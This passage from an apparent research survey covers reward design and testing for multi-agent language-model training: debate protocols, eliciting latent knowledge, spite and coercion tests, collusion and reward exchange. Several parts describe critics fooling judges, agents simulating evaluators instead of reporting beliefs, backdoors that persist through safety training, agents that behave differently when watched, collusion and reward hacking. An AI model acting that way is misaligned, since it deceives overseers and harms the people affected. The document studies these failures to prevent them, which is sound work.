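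Keeping that accuracy is more useful than the two-point gain. A developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and may continue training well past that point.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a word limit, the arguments grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, though letting the solver reply made up for this.

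The critic earns more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, so it never gains by admitting that the solver is right. The method relies on criticism of correct solutions usually failing to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues made the solver more accurate, but that its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team suggests that the results differed partly because the Wells team's model had already nearly mastered its problems, which led that team to limit the model's reasoning.

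Both experiments measured accuracy, which a solver can improve by learning mathematics or by abandoning false answers. The results therefore show that debate protects the reward signal, but not how much it changes a model's willingness to lie.

Judges also differ in how much they learn from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

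Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions, accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% to 48.8%). Groups of people did best with weighted voting, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The human experiments included 507 decisions in total.

AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy. When the judges in a group were all alike, minority judges who were right gave up their answers more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs.

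The human result is encouraging, but it would give debaters only a modest incentive to be honest in training. The judges chose between two statements, so 57.6% accuracy means that the debater defending the false one still wins 42.4% of the time. These debaters also had not trained against their judges, and the runs without word limits show that training can teach a critic to exploit weaknesses that an untrained critic never uses.

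### Rewarding truth without rewarding belief

Even a judge that makes no mistakes during training cannot guarantee an honest agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which these schemes tend to treat as the same property. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the agent considers most likely. A developer can sometimes check whether an answer is correct, but cannot directly access the agent's beliefs and so cannot make the reward depend on them.

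Rewarding correct answers can still make honesty the best policy. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, if an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are always correct. The agent's honest answers are then the same as the true ones, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty.

Rewarding agents for matching an evaluator's judgment stops favoring honesty when the evaluator makes predictable mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and an agent earns reward for matching the label. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of programs, nobody can predict the errors, and an agent that knows the truth does best by reporting it. But if the engineer always approves one kind of faulty program, and that kind makes up 10% of the training set, an honest agent matches 90% of the labels while one that predicts the engineer's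 verdict matches all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every agent that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator and so be dishonest.

Their main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the engineer labels every training program correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder ones. An agent that reports its beliefs and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict then give the same answers throughout training and receive the same rewards. If nothing else in the training method favors one over the other, it may produce either. The theorem does not establish how likely it is to produce the dishonest one.

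Peer prediction has a version of the same problem. An inspector may know that a program is safe but also that a misleading warning will probably fool its peer. If the inspector expects the peer to report H with probability 0.8, it earns 0.68 by reporting H too and only 0.18 by telling the truth. Written answers might reduce the problem. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model's answer can help the expert predict a less informed model's answer, much as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This works only if the expert can follow the better-informed model's explanation.

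The theorem applies to training that treats all equally capable agents alike, so a developer could avoid it by using a training method that favors honest ones. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. This would reward a model more directly for reporting what it believes, but only if researchers can identify those beliefs, and Friedl and colleagues caution that AI systems may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret.

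## Testing whether a trained agent is conflict-prone

An agent that attacks its rivals in a game that rewards attacks may be doing so only for the reward. Evidence of spite has to come from situations where harming others earns nothing. This requirement fits the definition of a preference in Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a research plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Under that definition, a system prefers a consequence if, in a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses actions that it believes will make that consequence more likely.

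To find out where a trained agent's behaviour came from, the developer needs to compare agents that differ only in how they were rewarded. Testing a single agent is not enough, because the model may have been hostile or deceitful before training.

### Training groups that differ only in reward

The developer takes copies of one model and trains half on absolute reward and half on their own payoff minus the opponent's (λ = −1). Both groups play the same game with the same prompts, number of updates and computing budget. Selfish and spiteful agents should act differently in this game, as in Gathering with plentiful apples.

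The two groups can differ in unintended ways. If the baseline includes the opponent's reward from the same game, the absolute-reward group is also trained to compete, so both groups need baselines from separate games. A difference between two payoffs usually varies more than a single payoff, which makes the updates larger. Dividing each group's rewards by a fixed constant can correct this without changing λ.

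Opponents are harder to equalise between the two groups. In self-play, agents trained on relative reward face more hostile opponents than the other group does, and being attacked might make them vengeful regardless of their own reward. Training both groups against the same fixed opponents removes this difference, but the agents may then learn tricks that work only on those opponents. Developers should run both versions if they can.

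Both groups must also learn the game. In the bargaining experiment described earlier, training at λ = −1 broke down, so there was no competent agent to test. And if agents almost never try a harmful action during training, relative reward can't reinforce it, so finding no spite afterwards would be uninformative.

Training can change a model regardless of what is rewarded, and a group trained with random rewards helps measure this effect. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a model from Google's Gemma family on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some copies were rewarded for their moral reasoning, as scored by another model, and others received random rewards from the same range. In later tests, the random-reward copies behaved much like the untrained model, while the morally trained copies did not. Comparisons with a random-reward group and the untrained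 model would also help in a test of relative reward.

### Harm, lies and retaliation in new games

After training, every agent plays new games in which it is rewarded only for its own points and is told so plainly in the prompt. The opponents follow fixed scripts, so they treat all the agents alike.

To test for spite, the game lets an agent give up 1 point to make its opponent lose 5. The game then ends, and the opponent never learns what happened. An agent that maximizes only its own points always refuses. By the harm inequality, an agent accepts if its λ is below −0.2. Repeating the test with different point amounts gives an estimate of λ. For example, if the agent accepts the first offer but won't give up 1 point to make the opponent lose 2, its λ lies between −0.5 and −0.2.

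A careless agent will sometimes choose the harmful option by mistake. To detect this, some games should include an option to give up 1 point with no other effect. An agent that takes this option as often as the harmful one is probably confused. The developer should also vary which player is ahead. An agent that does harm only when it is behind may dislike inequality, but that cannot explain harming an opponent who already has less.

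A test of honesty could use two boxes, one of which holds 10 points for the other player. The agent knows which one, and the other player asks it where to look. In the first version, the agent gets 3 points whichever box the other player opens, so a lie would hurt the other player without benefiting the agent. In the second, the agent gets the 10 points if the other player opens the empty box, which tests whether it will lie for gain. A neutral question beforehand, as in KnownLieBench, confirms that the agent knows the answer. To test whether agents keep their promises, *M3-BENCH* (2026) gives a judge model each message and the speaker's action in that round, so the judge can check whether they match.

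Lying alone is not a reliable sign of competition. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put agents running on GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation, with prompts that did not mention deception. The agents deceived in 28.65% of messages when their goals were fully aligned and in 21.65% when they were competing. The reward comparison therefore depends on the difference in lying rates between the two training groups, not on either rate alone.

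Retaliation needs the most care, because Taylor and the Center on Long-Term Risk both want tests that separate vengefulness from useful punishment. Suppose the opponent takes 5 points from the agent, which can then give up 1 point to make the opponent lose 5. With ten rounds left, this may deter another theft. In the last round, with nobody watching, it cannot. The following table shows how three simple types of agent would behave:

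| Situation | Wants its own points | Wants others to lose | Wants revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly, secret harm to a stranger | Refuses | Harms | Refuses |
| Lie that earns nothing but hurts the listener | No reason to lie | Lies | No reason to lie |
| Punishing a thief with ten rounds left | Punishes if it deters | Punishes | Punishes |
| Punishing a thief in the last round | Refuses | Punishes | Punishes |
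| Harming a bystander after a theft | Refuses | Harms | Refuses |

Letting the agent choose the size of the punishment would also show whether it responds disproportionately. Some thefts should be more severe than any the agent encountered in training, because training doesn't test threats that no one has had to carry out.

Each test needs several different games. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 49 small language models on each of 15 games and tested them on the others. The pairing of training game and test game accounted for 77.1% of the variation in how well training carried over, while the choice of model accounted for only 2.8%. The researchers measured how closely models matched equilibrium play, not spite, but their result gives reason to distrust conclusions from a single test game.

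The choice of training game also matters. *Pedagogical Games* reports that moral training on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%, but only with repeated public goods games, in which members of a group contribute to a shared pot. Two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect. Relative reward might therefore produce lasting spite in one game even if it does not in another.

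### How many trials and training runs

Suppose agents trained on absolute reward choose the harmful option in 5% of trials and agents trained on relative reward do so in 10%. For comparing two rates p₁ and p₂, *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of trials per group:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. With rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 435 trials per group. It falls to about 75 for rates of 5% and 20%, and rises to about 2,300 for rates of 1% and 2%.

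The formula assumes independent trials, but asking an agent the same question 435 times mostly shows how it answers that question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work in which accounting for repeated answers more than tripled the usual margin of error. If each scenario runs 20 times and answers within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of trials rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Each group then needs about 2,090 trials across about 105 scenarios.

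Repeated trials of one trained agent measure only that agent, however many there are. The developer wants to know what a reward structure tends to produce, and another training run with the same reward may end differently. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, two of eight runs became greedy under a method that usually produced cooperation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports accuracies of about 76%, 76% and 68.7% for three runs of one language-model training recipe. The repeats overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. Some other measures hardly changed between runs, so a developer should run a small pilot to see how much the harm rate varies from run to run.

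Suppose the rate of harm varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With one run per group, the two groups would differ by more than 5 points nearly 40% of the time, even if both rewards had the same effect. More trials per agent would not lower that figure. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% power takes about ten runs per group, and slightly more in practice because the developer must also estimate the variation.

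Three runs per group is a common compromise, but too few for a simple test that makes no assumptions about how the rates vary. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every relative-reward run is more harmful than every absolute-reward run, a split that extreme in either direction would occur by chance 10% of the time. With four runs per group, the figure is about 3%.

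Failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. The developer should decide in advance how small a difference would be harmless and test whether the true difference is smaller than that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests and compares a model with itself to check that the method doesn't report differences that aren't there.

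Developers can also check the test itself by running it on a model they have deliberately made spiteful. Taylor describes experiments in which Maxime Riché fine-tunes a model to act spitefully in scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma and then tests it in other settings. If a model known to be spiteful does not show its spite in the new games, another agent's good result in those games is little evidence that it isn't spiteful.

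### Testing again after further fine-tuning

A tendency that disappears after a little ordinary training is less worrying than one that lasts. The developer can give every group the same further fine-tuning, such as normal assistant work with no rivals, and repeat the tests at several points. The developer can also train separate copies of both groups on the original game under absolute reward. If agents from the relative-reward group stop attacking in that game but still give up reward to harm opponents in other games, the new reward has corrected their play in the original game without removing their disposition to harm opponents.

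Further training can also hide a tendency. Taylor describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a certain phrase. Later safety training without the phrase did not always remove the behaviour. A prompt announcing a tournament could similarly trigger competitive behaviour in an agent trained to compete. The final tests should therefore include both neutral prompts and prompts that resemble the original competition, while still rewarding agents only for their own points.

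### Competitive behaviour that comes from the prompt

Prompts can have large effects without any training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4 debated three kinds of task. In the competitive version, the prompt threatened the loser with removal. Another model scored the debaters for exaggeration, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery:

| Task | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat of removal and fair judge |
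|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Higher scores mean more competitive behaviour. The fair judge commented on the quality of each answer after every round. A developer who trains one group with a tournament prompt and the other with a neutral one could not separate the prompt's effect from the reward's.

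The models' explanations of their own behaviour were no more stable. After each debate, the researchers told each model that it had won or lost and asked what had made it compete too hard. o3 attributed this to the rules 7.0% of the time when told it had won and 86.0% when told it had lost. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 42.1% when told it had won and 1.8% when told it had lost. Asking an agent about its motives is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does when causing harm lowers its score.

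### Aggression that protects and threats that stay hidden

Counting attacks can also mislead. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained agents in Harvest, the apple-picking game, and counted how often they fired at each other. In one version, each agent's reward also included the points of the agents it was linked to in a network. In all but one of the five-agent networks where they compared aggression, at least one of the best-connected agents was among the two that fired most, even though these agents collected the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca conclude that the best-connected agents were protecting their neighbours' apples from players who picked too many.

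The exception was a star-shaped network, with one agent linked to all the others. The central agent learned to punish overpicking in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at each other indiscriminately to get more apples for themselves. A developer could tell the two kinds of aggression apart by adding one scripted player that overpicks and another that leaves enough for the apples to regrow. An agent that fires to protect the apple supply should fire mainly at the player that overpicks.

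Coercion can go unnoticed because a threat that works need never be carried out. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?* describes a simple foraging game in which one "Tyrant" agent can penalise the others at will. The group's reward was nearly the same as in a game without this imbalance of power, and only an index that tracks how agents give way to credible threats showed the difference. Another way to detect coercion is to remove the powerful agent's ability to penalise, tell the others, and see whether their behaviour changes.

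Developers testing language models should measure how often an agent makes threats separately from how often those threats work. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to get another's approval, and 943 approvals followed a threat. But 99.7% of these came in the first reply or after the threatening agent had also argued its case, so the arguments rather than the threats may have persuaded the other agent. Replaying the same conversations without the threats would help show whether the threats made a difference. Threats could also backfire. In one experiment, 44.7% of the runs with coercion ended without a deal.

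### Pressure from a persona

An agent may behave well until a prompt asks it to play a different character. Singh tested this with 205 moral scenarios and five kinds of hostile persona prompt, including appeals to authority and fictional role-play. Each choice received a score from 0 to 1 for how unethical it was. The table shows averages over five seeds:

| Training | Score without a persona | Average increase with a persona |
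|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Reward for moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Both trained groups met hostile personas in a quarter of their training games, so exposure to them cannot explain the difference between the groups. Without a persona, the three models scored almost the same, so a developer who tested only with ordinary prompts would have missed most of the effect of training. The persona tests also need the untrained model for comparison, because its behaviour worsened sharply with a persona even though no reward had taught it to misbehave.

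Moral training protected the model only partly, since role-playing a scheming fictional character still raised its score from 0.045 to 0.167. The training also lowered accuracy on a benchmark of moral judgments by about 11 percentage points. Singh notes that one research group wrote the scenario ratings, and that nobody had checked the judge's moral scores against human opinion.

### The limits of toy dilemmas

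Most of the tests above are small games, and relying on these alone is risky. Models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, so they may repeat a familiar answer that doesn't reflect how they would act in unfamiliar situations. Their choices can also change with the story around a game even when the payoffs stay the same. Removing the game's name and using several stories reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them.

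Weak strategic skill can make an agent look safer than it is. An agent that fails to notice a profitable betrayal will appear cooperative, and may stop cooperating once it becomes more capable. The developer should therefore check that the agent can work out which action earns the most points before concluding that it prefers to cooperate.

Finally, an agent may recognise that it is being tested. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that describing an exchange as observed was enough on its own to change how language-model agents communicated. A bare payoff table is easy to recognise as a test because it looks little like real work. More realistic simulations are harder to recognise, but their results are also harder to interpret, because an agent may fail to cooperate through poor reasoning, a misunderstanding or hostility.

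One alternative, which draws on a workshop at the 2025 Cooperative AI Summer Retreat, is to study the properties that affect whether agents come into conflict, instead of judging agents by the outcome of a whole dilemma. These properties include spite, a wish to end up ahead of others, willingness to coerce, honesty, keeping commitments and vulnerability to exploitation. Researchers would measure how much of each property an agent has and, in separate experiments, how each one affects interactions between agents. For example, they could test for spite in a dispute over a shared calendar, a code review and a negotiation, none of which needs to look like a game.

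This approach depends on choosing and defining the right properties. If researchers overlook an important property or define it badly, an agent could pass every test and still cause conflict, and the researchers might have to discard earlier results. Properties also overlap, and some may appear only with certain other agents. For example, an agent could be considerate towards copies of itself but spiteful towards another company's agents.

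Full simulations therefore remain useful as a check on the separate tests. A developer could use the tests to predict which agents will fight in a complex negotiation, then run the negotiation. When two measures of the same property disagree, Taylor suggests seeing which one better predicts behaviour in new contexts. Taylor also warns that a measure becomes much less useful once developers train on it, so some tests should never become part of the reward.

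## Choosing a reward structure and weighing its costs

A developer can test how a trained agent behaves only after paying to train it, so it is cheaper to choose the reward carefully at the start. The choice depends mainly on which other agents the trained agent will meet and whether the same developer controls them.

| Reward | What it favours | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual (λ = 0) | The agent's own gain, whatever it costs others | Greed in social dilemmas | Agents seldom affect each other, or each bears most of the harm it causes |
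| Shared (λ = 1) | The highest total | Selfish outsiders can exploit the agents, and it is hard to tell who earned the reward | One developer's team, working without outsiders |
| Opposed (λ = −1) | Beating the opponent, if necessary by harming it | Players lose the gains from cooperation and may learn spite | Tasks that are zero-sum anyway, such as poker or debate |
| Reciprocal, as in Advantage Alignment | Cooperating with partners that cooperate | Training needs both players' rewards and careful tuning | Repeated dealings with unfamiliar partners |
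| Added penalties | Avoiding particular harms | They cover only what the developer can measure | The main reward leaves out a known harm |

A developer can combine these options, for example by adding a penalty to a shared reward. λ can also lie between 0 and 1, and agents often need much less than full sharing to cooperate.

### Finding the least sharing that makes cooperation pay

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate how much sharing a game needs. In their scheme, called reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In a game with n agents, each one ends up with

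s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

The aim is to find the largest s at which cooperating pays best whatever the other agents do.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Suppose each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperating earns more when s is below 0.6. If the other agent defects, cooperating earns 5(1 − s) and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when s is below 0.8. Cooperating is therefore the better choice whatever the other agent does if each agent keeps less than 60% of its own reward. At exactly 60%, an agent whose partner cooperates earns the same either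 way.

An agent that keeps 60% and receives 40% of its partner's reward has the same incentives as one with λ = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The harm inequality gives the same answer. Defecting against a cooperator earns 2 extra points and makes the partner lose 3, which pays at any λ below 2/3. For n agents, the conversion is

λ = (1 − s) / (s(n − 1)).

In the 2023 paper's example, an agent always gains 1 point by defecting and always gives its partner 3 by cooperating. Each agent can keep 75% of its reward, which corresponds to a λ of 1/3. If a third agent joins and cooperating gives 1.5 points to each of the other two, the share an agent can keep falls to 60%. λ is still 1/3, but each agent must now give part of its reward to two others instead of one.

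Agents can keep more of their own rewards if sharing follows the structure of the game. Suppose each of three agents can help only the next one in a circle, again giving it 3 points. If each agent shares equally with the other two, it can keep 60% of its reward. If each shares only with the agent that can help it, it can keep 75%.

A developer who writes all rewards can set λ directly and ignore how much each agent keeps. That share matters when agents belong to different companies and must pay each other out of real earnings. Reward exchange then requires a binding agreement and a currency that all parties value equally.

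Many games are too complicated for this calculation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, instead find the threshold by training:

1. Train agents on individual reward, starting with one agent and adding the others gradually.
2. Lower s in steps, and continue training the same agents at each step.
3. Choose the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total.

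The agents begin with selfish habits, so they cooperate at the end only if the incentive is strong enough to change those habits.

The researchers ran this procedure five times on games with seven agents. In Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing in a patch that the agents strip bare, the average total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. The threshold therefore lies between those values, or a λ of about 0.33 to 0.40. In Clean Up, a version of the river-cleaning game described earlier, the threshold lay between s = 0.25 and s = 0.29, or a λ of about 0.4 to 0.5. In one recording of that game, an agent came to spend all its time cleaning, picked no apples, and got its reward from its share of the other agents' rewards.

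New agents trained directly at the threshold level of sharing did better in both games than agents with fully shared reward. This is probably because a shared reward depends mostly on what the other six agents do, so an agent has trouble learning which of its own actions helped and may stop contributing.

Group size also affects whether individual reward works. With individual reward, groups of two to four managed the apples in Commons Harvest well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches because each agent lost less from its own overpicking. A developer who tests a small group could conclude that individual reward is safe and then deploy a larger group where it isn't.

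A group can earn a low total even when its agents don't need to share. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the total. Some mushrooms rewarded the whole group, and eating them made more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent would have gained by choosing them. The benefit came so late that agents trained without the gradual increase in group size failed to learn this. A developer should therefore check whether selfish behaviour benefits an agent before changing the reward to discourage it.

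### Penalties for particular harms

Sharing reward makes an agent care about the other players' results in general. A penalty can target one kind of harm. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, published in May, combine three penalties in one reward:

own payoff − w₁ × exploitability − w₂ × collusion − w₃ × harm to outsiders.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ differ from game to game. Exploitability is how much more than a fair payoff hostile opponents earn against the agent. Collusion is how often the agent goes along with a partner that invites harmful coordination, such as keeping bids low in an auction. The measure of harm to outsiders depends on the game, and in some games it is instead a measure of harm to the players themselves, such as the share of negotiations that break down.

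The method measures payoff, exploitability and collusion against separate groups of opponents, and no opponent strategy appears in more than one group. Otherwise, training could reward and penalise the same action against the same opponent.

Arumugam and colleagues tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models with about four billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate about 32,000 example games and then applied the new reward. The table shows exploitability, so lower is better. The two models played different negotiation games. The table omits Gemma's prisoner's dilemma results because the paper's figures for them conflict.

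| Game and model | Original model | After imitation | After the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Auction, Gemma | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Auction, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Negotiation, Gemma | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Negotiation, Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Kuhn Poker, Gemma | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kuhn Poker, Qwen | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.00 at best, 0.85 at the end |

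Imitating cooperative play can backfire. In negotiation, Gemma learned to concede on every item, and hostile opponents took advantage. The new reward reversed this and raised Gemma's payoff from its original 6.04 to 10.93. The last version of a model may not be the best one to use, since Qwen's resistance to exploitation in poker had collapsed by the end of training.

It is unclear how much the penalties contributed to any of this. Arumugam and colleagues did not train a model on payoff alone for comparison, and their published algorithm appears to cancel the penalties. It subtracts the average reward of several runs from each run's reward, so a penalty that is the same for every run has no effect on training.

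The paper explains this problem and says that each run needs its own penalty. But its algorithm calculates one penalty for all the runs against a given opponent and subtracts it from each run. It then subtracts the runs' average in each round, which cancels the penalty. If the experiments followed that algorithm, the improvements came from training on payoff alone. A developer can catch this mistake by doubling a penalty's weight and checking whether the advantages change.

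Even when a penalty for exploitability works, it protects an agent only against the opponents used to measure exploitability. An agent with zero measured exploitability may still lose to a strategy that was not included in the measurement. All five games in the paper also had just two players.

### Discretion without lying

Some agents have good reason to keep information from others. A tenant's agent that tells the landlord the most its client can pay has been candid, but has also harmed the person it works for. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, published in September, train language models to protect their principal, the person or organisation they act for, by withholding such information from a counterparty. The reward for each reply is

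utility − 0.5 × leakage.

Utility measures progress on the principal's task, from 0 to 1. To measure leakage, a second model plays the counterparty and tries to infer the principal's private facts from the reply. A judge then scores how much it recovered, giving more weight to facts that would do more damage if revealed. Suppose the tenant's maximum rent has a weight of 3 and the moving date a weight of 1. A reply that fully serves the task gets a reward of 1 if it reveals neither fact. If it reveals only the maximum rent, its leakage is 3/4 and its reward is 0.625.

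Training reduced leakage without making the agents less useful:

| Model | Leakage, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% and 19.0% | 52.5% and 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% and 5.6% | 58.1% and 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% and 13.0% | 51.5% and 62.5% |

The Qwen and Llama models kept more than 80% of their reduction in leakage when a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the counterparty. Training the models to ignore fabricated endorsements and false urgency also raised the share of correct decisions they made for the principal by 12 to 29 percentage points.

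This reward does not distinguish discretion from lying. If a tenant can pay up to $2,000 and the landlord asks for the limit, the tenant's agent can decline to say, which is discretion, or claim the limit is $1,700, which is a lie. Neither reply reveals the true limit, so both have zero leakage, and the lie might score higher on utility if it seems likely to get a lower rent.

The trained models do not seem to have taken this opportunity. The researchers took 500 replies from each model before and after training, had a judge flag false or misleading statements, and checked the flagged ones by hand. At most 3.1% of replies contained such statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. But the leakage reward did not penalise lying, so a longer run or a model that explores more could give a different result.

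A developer has the principal's private record, so they can check the agent's statements against it and add the missing penalty. The agent also needs to know which facts it must disclose. *Loyal Agents* puts legal and safety duties ahead of the principal's interests, but its tests leave out cases where disclosure is required, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. An agent that passes those tests might still hide something it is obliged to reveal.

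Misleading truths are harder to handle. An agent might say, accurately, that its client has seen cheaper flats, without adding that the client disliked them all. Huang, Chen and their colleagues consider the line between acceptable ambiguity and deception unsettled even among people, and do not try to draw it. Being discreet with a landlord is no reason for an agent to withhold bad news from its client. Within a team, where the developer wants full reports, rewards for accuracy or peer prediction work better than a penalty for leakage.

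### Whether removing spite invites worse offers

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that removing spite from a well-aligned AI system, one with the goals its developers intend, could lead misaligned rivals to offer it worse deals. The Center expects this effect to be small. A rival will change its offer only if it learns that the system has become less spiteful, and it may know little about how the developer trained the system. It may also have already committed to a bargaining strategy. The Center also thinks that reducing spite matters most when alignment has failed, and in that case the system getting worse offers does not share human values anyway. Overall, it considers reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

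The point about rivals' ignorance is most convincing for a single encounter between strangers. If the same agents meet repeatedly, a rival can learn from experience that an agent gives way. But the agent can then also deter rivals without spite, because it can gain more than it loses by punishing one theft if that prevents the next. Removing spite is therefore likely to hurt an agent mainly in one-off dealings where agents can inspect each other's preferences, perhaps by reading each other's code. A developer who expects many such dealings has more reason to worry about removing spite.

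### Whether cooperation needs punishment

Agents that never punish are easy to exploit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism for this reason, and points out that companies would be unlikely to deploy an agent that always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. It also notes that punitiveness can help or harm cooperation, depending on context.

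The 2023 paper on reward exchange argues for doing without punishment. Selfish agents can punish cooperators to stop them from succeeding. It can also be hard to detect who has stopped cooperating. And when agents can punish each other in an endlessly repeated game, many outcomes become stable, including bad ones. Reward exchange avoids these problems because agents gain by cooperating even in a single round.

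However, reward exchange works only among agents that have agreed to it, and an outsider who profits from defecting has no reason to agree. A developer who sets every reward in a training run can therefore do without punishment, but punishment is much harder to give up when agents meet strangers. In that setting, a developer can train agents to reciprocate, then use the last-round test from the previous section to check that they stop punishing when it no longer deters anyone.

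Developers can also encourage punishment by lowering an agent's reward whenever it earns less than the group's average. An agent that loses out to a cheat then has a reason to penalise the cheat, and experiments have found that this can help groups cooperate. But because this reward is relative, an agent that has fallen behind through bad luck has the same reason to attack whoever is ahead. Developers should therefore also test how the agent treats others that have done nothing wrong.

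### Whether shared reward breeds collusion

Cooperation among agents can harm everyone else. In the two-seller market, moving from individual to shared reward raises the price from 4 to 6 and the sellers' combined profit from 32 to 36. Economists measure buyers' benefit as the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. This benefit falls from 32 to 18, a loss of 14 points compared with the sellers' gain of 4.

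Strictly opposed reward severely harms the sellers but raises the buyers' benefit to 72. Whether conflict between agents is harmful therefore depends on whose outcomes the developer counts.

Individual reward does not rule out collusion. Arumugam and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two purchasing agents for different organisations each maximise their own reward. Over repeated dealings, they settle into a pattern of splitting prices that suits both organisations and raises costs for consumers. Such collusion usually depends on the threat that cheating will end it. Shared reward makes collusion easier, because restricting output then raises each agent's reward even in a single round, without any threat.

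The simplest precaution is to share reward only among agents that are supposed to be on the same side. If competing sellers must share a reward, the developer can include the buyers' reward in the total or penalise harm to buyers. An agent that checks a teammate's work needs a separate reward. If it shares the teammate's reward, reporting a fault lowers its own reward, which gives it an incentive to keep quiet.

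### Whether the skill gained from competition is worth the risk

*SPIRAL* found that zero-sum games can improve a model's reasoning, so avoiding them altogether could mean losing useful skills. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method such as debate depends on competition.

A developer could also keep the competition and try to influence the motive the model learns from it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a 2026 essay led by Maxime Riché, argues that reward determines a model's motives even less than it determines its actions. In a simulated business negotiation, honest collaboration, flattery and subtle coercion might all close the same deal and earn the same reward. The developer might therefore be able to reward winning and still steer the model towards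 the better motive, for example with prompts that present the contest as a game whose players have agreed to compete.

Some evidence supports this. Models trained on harmful examples can become misaligned in unrelated situations, but this misalignment largely disappears when the training presents the examples as educational. Telling a model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable can also reduce the spread of bad behaviour to other tasks. But Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* notes that models trained with such prompts still become somewhat misaligned. Riché acknowledges that no experiment has cleanly isolated the effect of motives, and that a model might learn to claim good intentions while acting on different ones.

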